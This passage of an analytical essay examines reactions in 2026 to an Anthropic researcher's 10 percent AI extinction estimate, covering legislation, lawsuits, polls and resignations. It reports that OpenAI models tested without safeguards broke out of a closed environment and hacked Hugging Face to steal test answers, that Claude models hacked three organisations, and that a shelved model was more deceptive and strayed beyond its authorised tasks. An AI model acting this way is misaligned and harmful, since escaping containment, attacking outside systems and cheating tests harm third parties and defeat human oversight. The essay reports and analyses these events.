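Hubinger's reply seems unlikely to have been marketing. Hubinger called the technology dangerous and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling it, which gives regulators a reason to intervene and investors a reason to hesitate. An advertisement could have called the technology dangerous but presented Anthropic as the company best able to control it. Anthropic may still have benefited. Karpf's main objection to Amodei's later proposals is that a company winning the race shouldn't get to decide how everyone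 runs it, whether or not the company is sincere.

Shendruk's complaint, like Narayanan and Kapoor's in 2024, is that nobody measured or calculated the number. She calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". Hinton more or less agrees, though he has given an estimate himself. He told CNN in August that anyone who states such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

That is a fair description of the figure, but it doesn't mean the danger is small, because nobody can calculate that the risk is below 1 percent either. Hubinger's claim about lacking a plan is also easier to check than his 10 percent estimate, because Anthropic could publish a plan and other researchers could say whether it would work.

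Some people who doubted that AI would cause extinction were alarmed for other reasons. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he blames systems in which a program repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. Such an agent becomes dangerous when its developers give it hacking tools, remove the model's restrictions, put few limits on its actions and let it run for days without supervision. Newport proposes that developers stop making these systems more powerful, which doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability of extinction. He thinks this would cost the companies almost nothing, but that seems optimistic now that they sell agents for increasingly long tasks.

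In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so building it isn't like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Hubinger didn't say whether his estimate already allows for what they will do, so readers can't tell how much he thinks better policies would lower it.

### What came before

Several developments that people might attribute to the estimate had begun in the summer. On 16 July Hugging Face reported an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities without their usual safeguards, in an environment closed off from the internet. The models broke out and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They were loose for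 several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations, starting as early as April.

These incidents came nowhere near threatening human survival, but they showed that AI agents could break out of test environments and do things nobody had asked for, and that companies might not notice. Coxon told Axios that the recent cyber incidents made the danger evident. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes a similar reaction. Its author had found written arguments about extinction convincing for years, but took the danger seriously only after the Hugging Face attack. One person's account can't establish how most people felt, but it is an example of how events can persuade people who aren't moved by probabilities.

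On 28 July employees of frontier AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which over 1,100 people signed, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. It warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research. Capabilities might then advance too fast for people to oversee, and no company or country could easily slow down alone without falling behind. The tools it asked the US government to support would therefore include ways for companies and countries to check that others are keeping to an agreement.

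The letter was a request for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Its case didn't rely on Hubinger's estimate, which didn't exist yet. By early August, the Center for AI Safety was reporting that AI leaders had said they were open to a collective slowdown.

### What followed

The table lists the main events in order, with the reason that connects each one to the September warnings or gives it another explanation.

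| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack by OpenAI's models | Earlier |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Earlier |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger replies with his estimate | |
| Soon after | Representative Khanna makes five demands | Khanna cites the 10 percent |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI development | He cites faster progress since the summer |
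| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cites alignment tests |
| Early October | The lead author of OpenAI's safety reports has quit | He criticises the company's culture |
| 8 October | Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave frontier labs | Same subject, a month later |
| 12 November | Nonprofits sue five AI companies | The suit cites company leaders' warnings |
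| Early December | Congress has three major proposals on frontier AI | At least one began before September |

Khanna's post is the clearest case of someone citing the estimate itself as a reason. Other politicians reacted to the episode more generally. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a British Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop".

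Coxon and Hubinger may well have affected when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and how many people read it, but there is less reason to think that they changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and it was published only four days after Coxon resigned. But Amodei wrote that he had become convinced of this "over the last few months", and the first reason he gives is how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", in an interview published five days before the resignation.

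Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but President Trump did not, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were raising the subject. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules target specific decisions by developers and don't require agreement on the probability of extinction.

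Alignment test results are enough to explain OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, although the decision became public less than three weeks after Hubinger's reply and could look like a response to public alarm. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to those results. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Public alarm might still have made OpenAI stricter about such results. Similarly, Anthropic based its November statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress on how fast it expected AI to improve.

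The November lawsuit does have a documented connection to warnings about AI, though only to warnings in general. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five companies under California's laws on unfair business practices, citing company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. The heads of three of these companies had signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so the nonprofits could have made much of this argument three years earlier. The September estimate may have changed how willing people were to bring such a case, but that can't be determined from the complaint.

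Some of what looks like Congress's reaction began before September. By early August Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend work on models that pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", and other members had proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their models down. Lichtenberg notes that Senator Bernie Sanders had also already been working on legislation to pause AI development. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three major proposals by 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; and the draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None has become law. The September warnings may have contributed to the revisions and the newer proposals, but so may the summer's hacks or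 the unpopularity of data centres before the midterm elections.

The dialogue on AI between the US and China is another example. The late September issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that the talks had begun. The two governments were reportedly planning them before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Coxon.

### Did public opinion change?

Polls in the weeks after the estimate found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, only one of which predates September.

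| Pollster and dates | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should US companies stop, slow down, continue or speed up? The first two options ended with "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
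| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% too quickly |

The wording made a large difference. CBS News found 55 percent in favour of stopping or slowing down, while Quinnipiac found 77 percent little more than a week later. Quinnipiac's question included a reason for the delay and a point at which it would end, which probably made both options more attractive. This 22-point gap is larger than the gap between Fox News' January result and any of the autumn results on whether AI is moving too fast.

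AP-NORC's question most closely matches the one Fox News asked in January. The increase from 59 to 64 percent is just larger than the margin of error for the difference between the two polls, about 4 points. But Fox News asked registered voters about the use of AI, and AP-NORC asked all adults about its development. A survey published in June had already found 63 percent saying AI was advancing too quickly. If that survey is the right baseline, opinion on speed hardly changed over the summer and the first weeks of autumn.

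The results by party make a general shift look even less likely. In both the January and the late September poll, 54 percent of Republicans said AI was moving too fast. Among Democrats, the share rose from 64 to 76 percent. The party figures from the two polls may not be fully comparable, because AP-NORC counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Still, the pattern fits a political explanation. In the midterm campaign, Democrats had begun attacking Trump's resistance to AI regulation, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

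People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily expect extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This is closer to Hubinger's fear, though harming people includes much more than killing everyone.

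The polls are consistent with the estimate having had a small effect on opinion, or none. It may still have made existing worries stronger, since people who already thought AI was moving too fast would give the same answer even if they became more worried. Better evidence could come from a poll that asked the same people in August and again in October how likely they thought extinction was and how much it affected their vote.

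### Speaking out, leaving and staying

The episode changed what some researchers were willing to say under their own names. Hubinger wrote his estimate as a reply to Coxon, so the resignation clearly prompted him to give it when he did. Marks and Benton also responded to Coxon. Confirming a colleague's account was probably easier than being the first to give it.

This openness began before September, since the signatories of the July letter had also given their names. But signing a carefully worded request to the government along with a thousand colleagues exposes a person less than telling the public that their own employer has no plan. A few posts in one week, mostly from one company, are only slight evidence of a new norm. The evidence would be stronger if more lab employees now published individual estimates or contradicted their companies on safety.

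It is also hard to show that more people left. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, as Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) describes. He called the company's culture "broken", which is a complaint about OpenAI rather than about the probability of extinction. Leike, Sharma and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever had resigned before Coxon did. To find out whether departures increased, someone would have to count the safety researchers who left each month before and after September, and compare their departure rate with that of other employees at the same companies.

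Yoshua Bengio argued for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), published a month after Coxon's post. Paul Christiano, by contrast, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. He was warning at the time of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", so he can't have thought the danger was exaggerated.

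Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano all consider the danger serious, yet Coxon left a frontier lab, Hubinger stayed at one and Christiano joined one. Their jobs explain part of this. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which makes models more capable. If he thinks capabilities are advancing too fast, stopping that work makes sense. Hubinger works on controlling the models, and Christiano's new role is to oversee a company's safety decisions. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has good reason to stay in such a job if they think it lowers the risk, and to leave if they think it mainly lends the company credibility, so the estimate alone doesn't determine the choice.

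The public argument may also have made some positions harder to hold. Lambert supports work on AI risks such as cyberattacks, but thinks the focus on extinction has pushed acceptable views towards the extremes. He expects people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", and finds it increasingly difficult to be worried about AI without being worried about extinction. Caution was still acceptable in the field in November, when more than half of the AI researchers in one policy survey wanted to slow or stop the most advanced development. But researchers who favour slowing down may avoid saying so if others will assume that they expect human extinction.
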